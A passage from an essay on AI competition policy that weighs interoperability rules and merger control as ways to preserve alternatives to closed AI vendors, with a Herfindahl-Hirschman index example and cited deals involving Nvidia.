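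Interoperability rules make it easier to switch to an alternative, whether open or closed. They would do little for Vercel's customers, who can already switch models easily, but could do much more for people with years of history in one company's assistant. If those people could move all of it to another assistant in an afternoon, closed vendors would have to compete harder for ordinary users even if no new open model appeared. But such rules don't create alternatives, so they would help very little if the only other assistants were much worse.

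Merger control protects the number of independent developers. Alderson worries that rising costs could leave only a handful, or that Beijing could merge its AI companies as it once merged its train makers. If two of six equal firms merge, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index rises from 1,667 to 2,222. US guidelines presume that a merger is illegal if it pushes the index above 1,800 and adds more than 100 points, so US authorities would have a strong case. They would have much less influence if Beijing ordered two Chinese developers to merge.

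Merger control also can't make a company publish a model. If a company stops releasing its weights without buying a competitor, the authorities have no merger to review. Many important deals aren't full mergers either, such as Nvidia's $5 billion investment in Safe Superintelligence, a startup founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist. But when companies do merge, regulators can make vague promises binding. For example, the authorities reviewing Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face could make its promises of neutrality a condition of approval, with penalties for breaking them.
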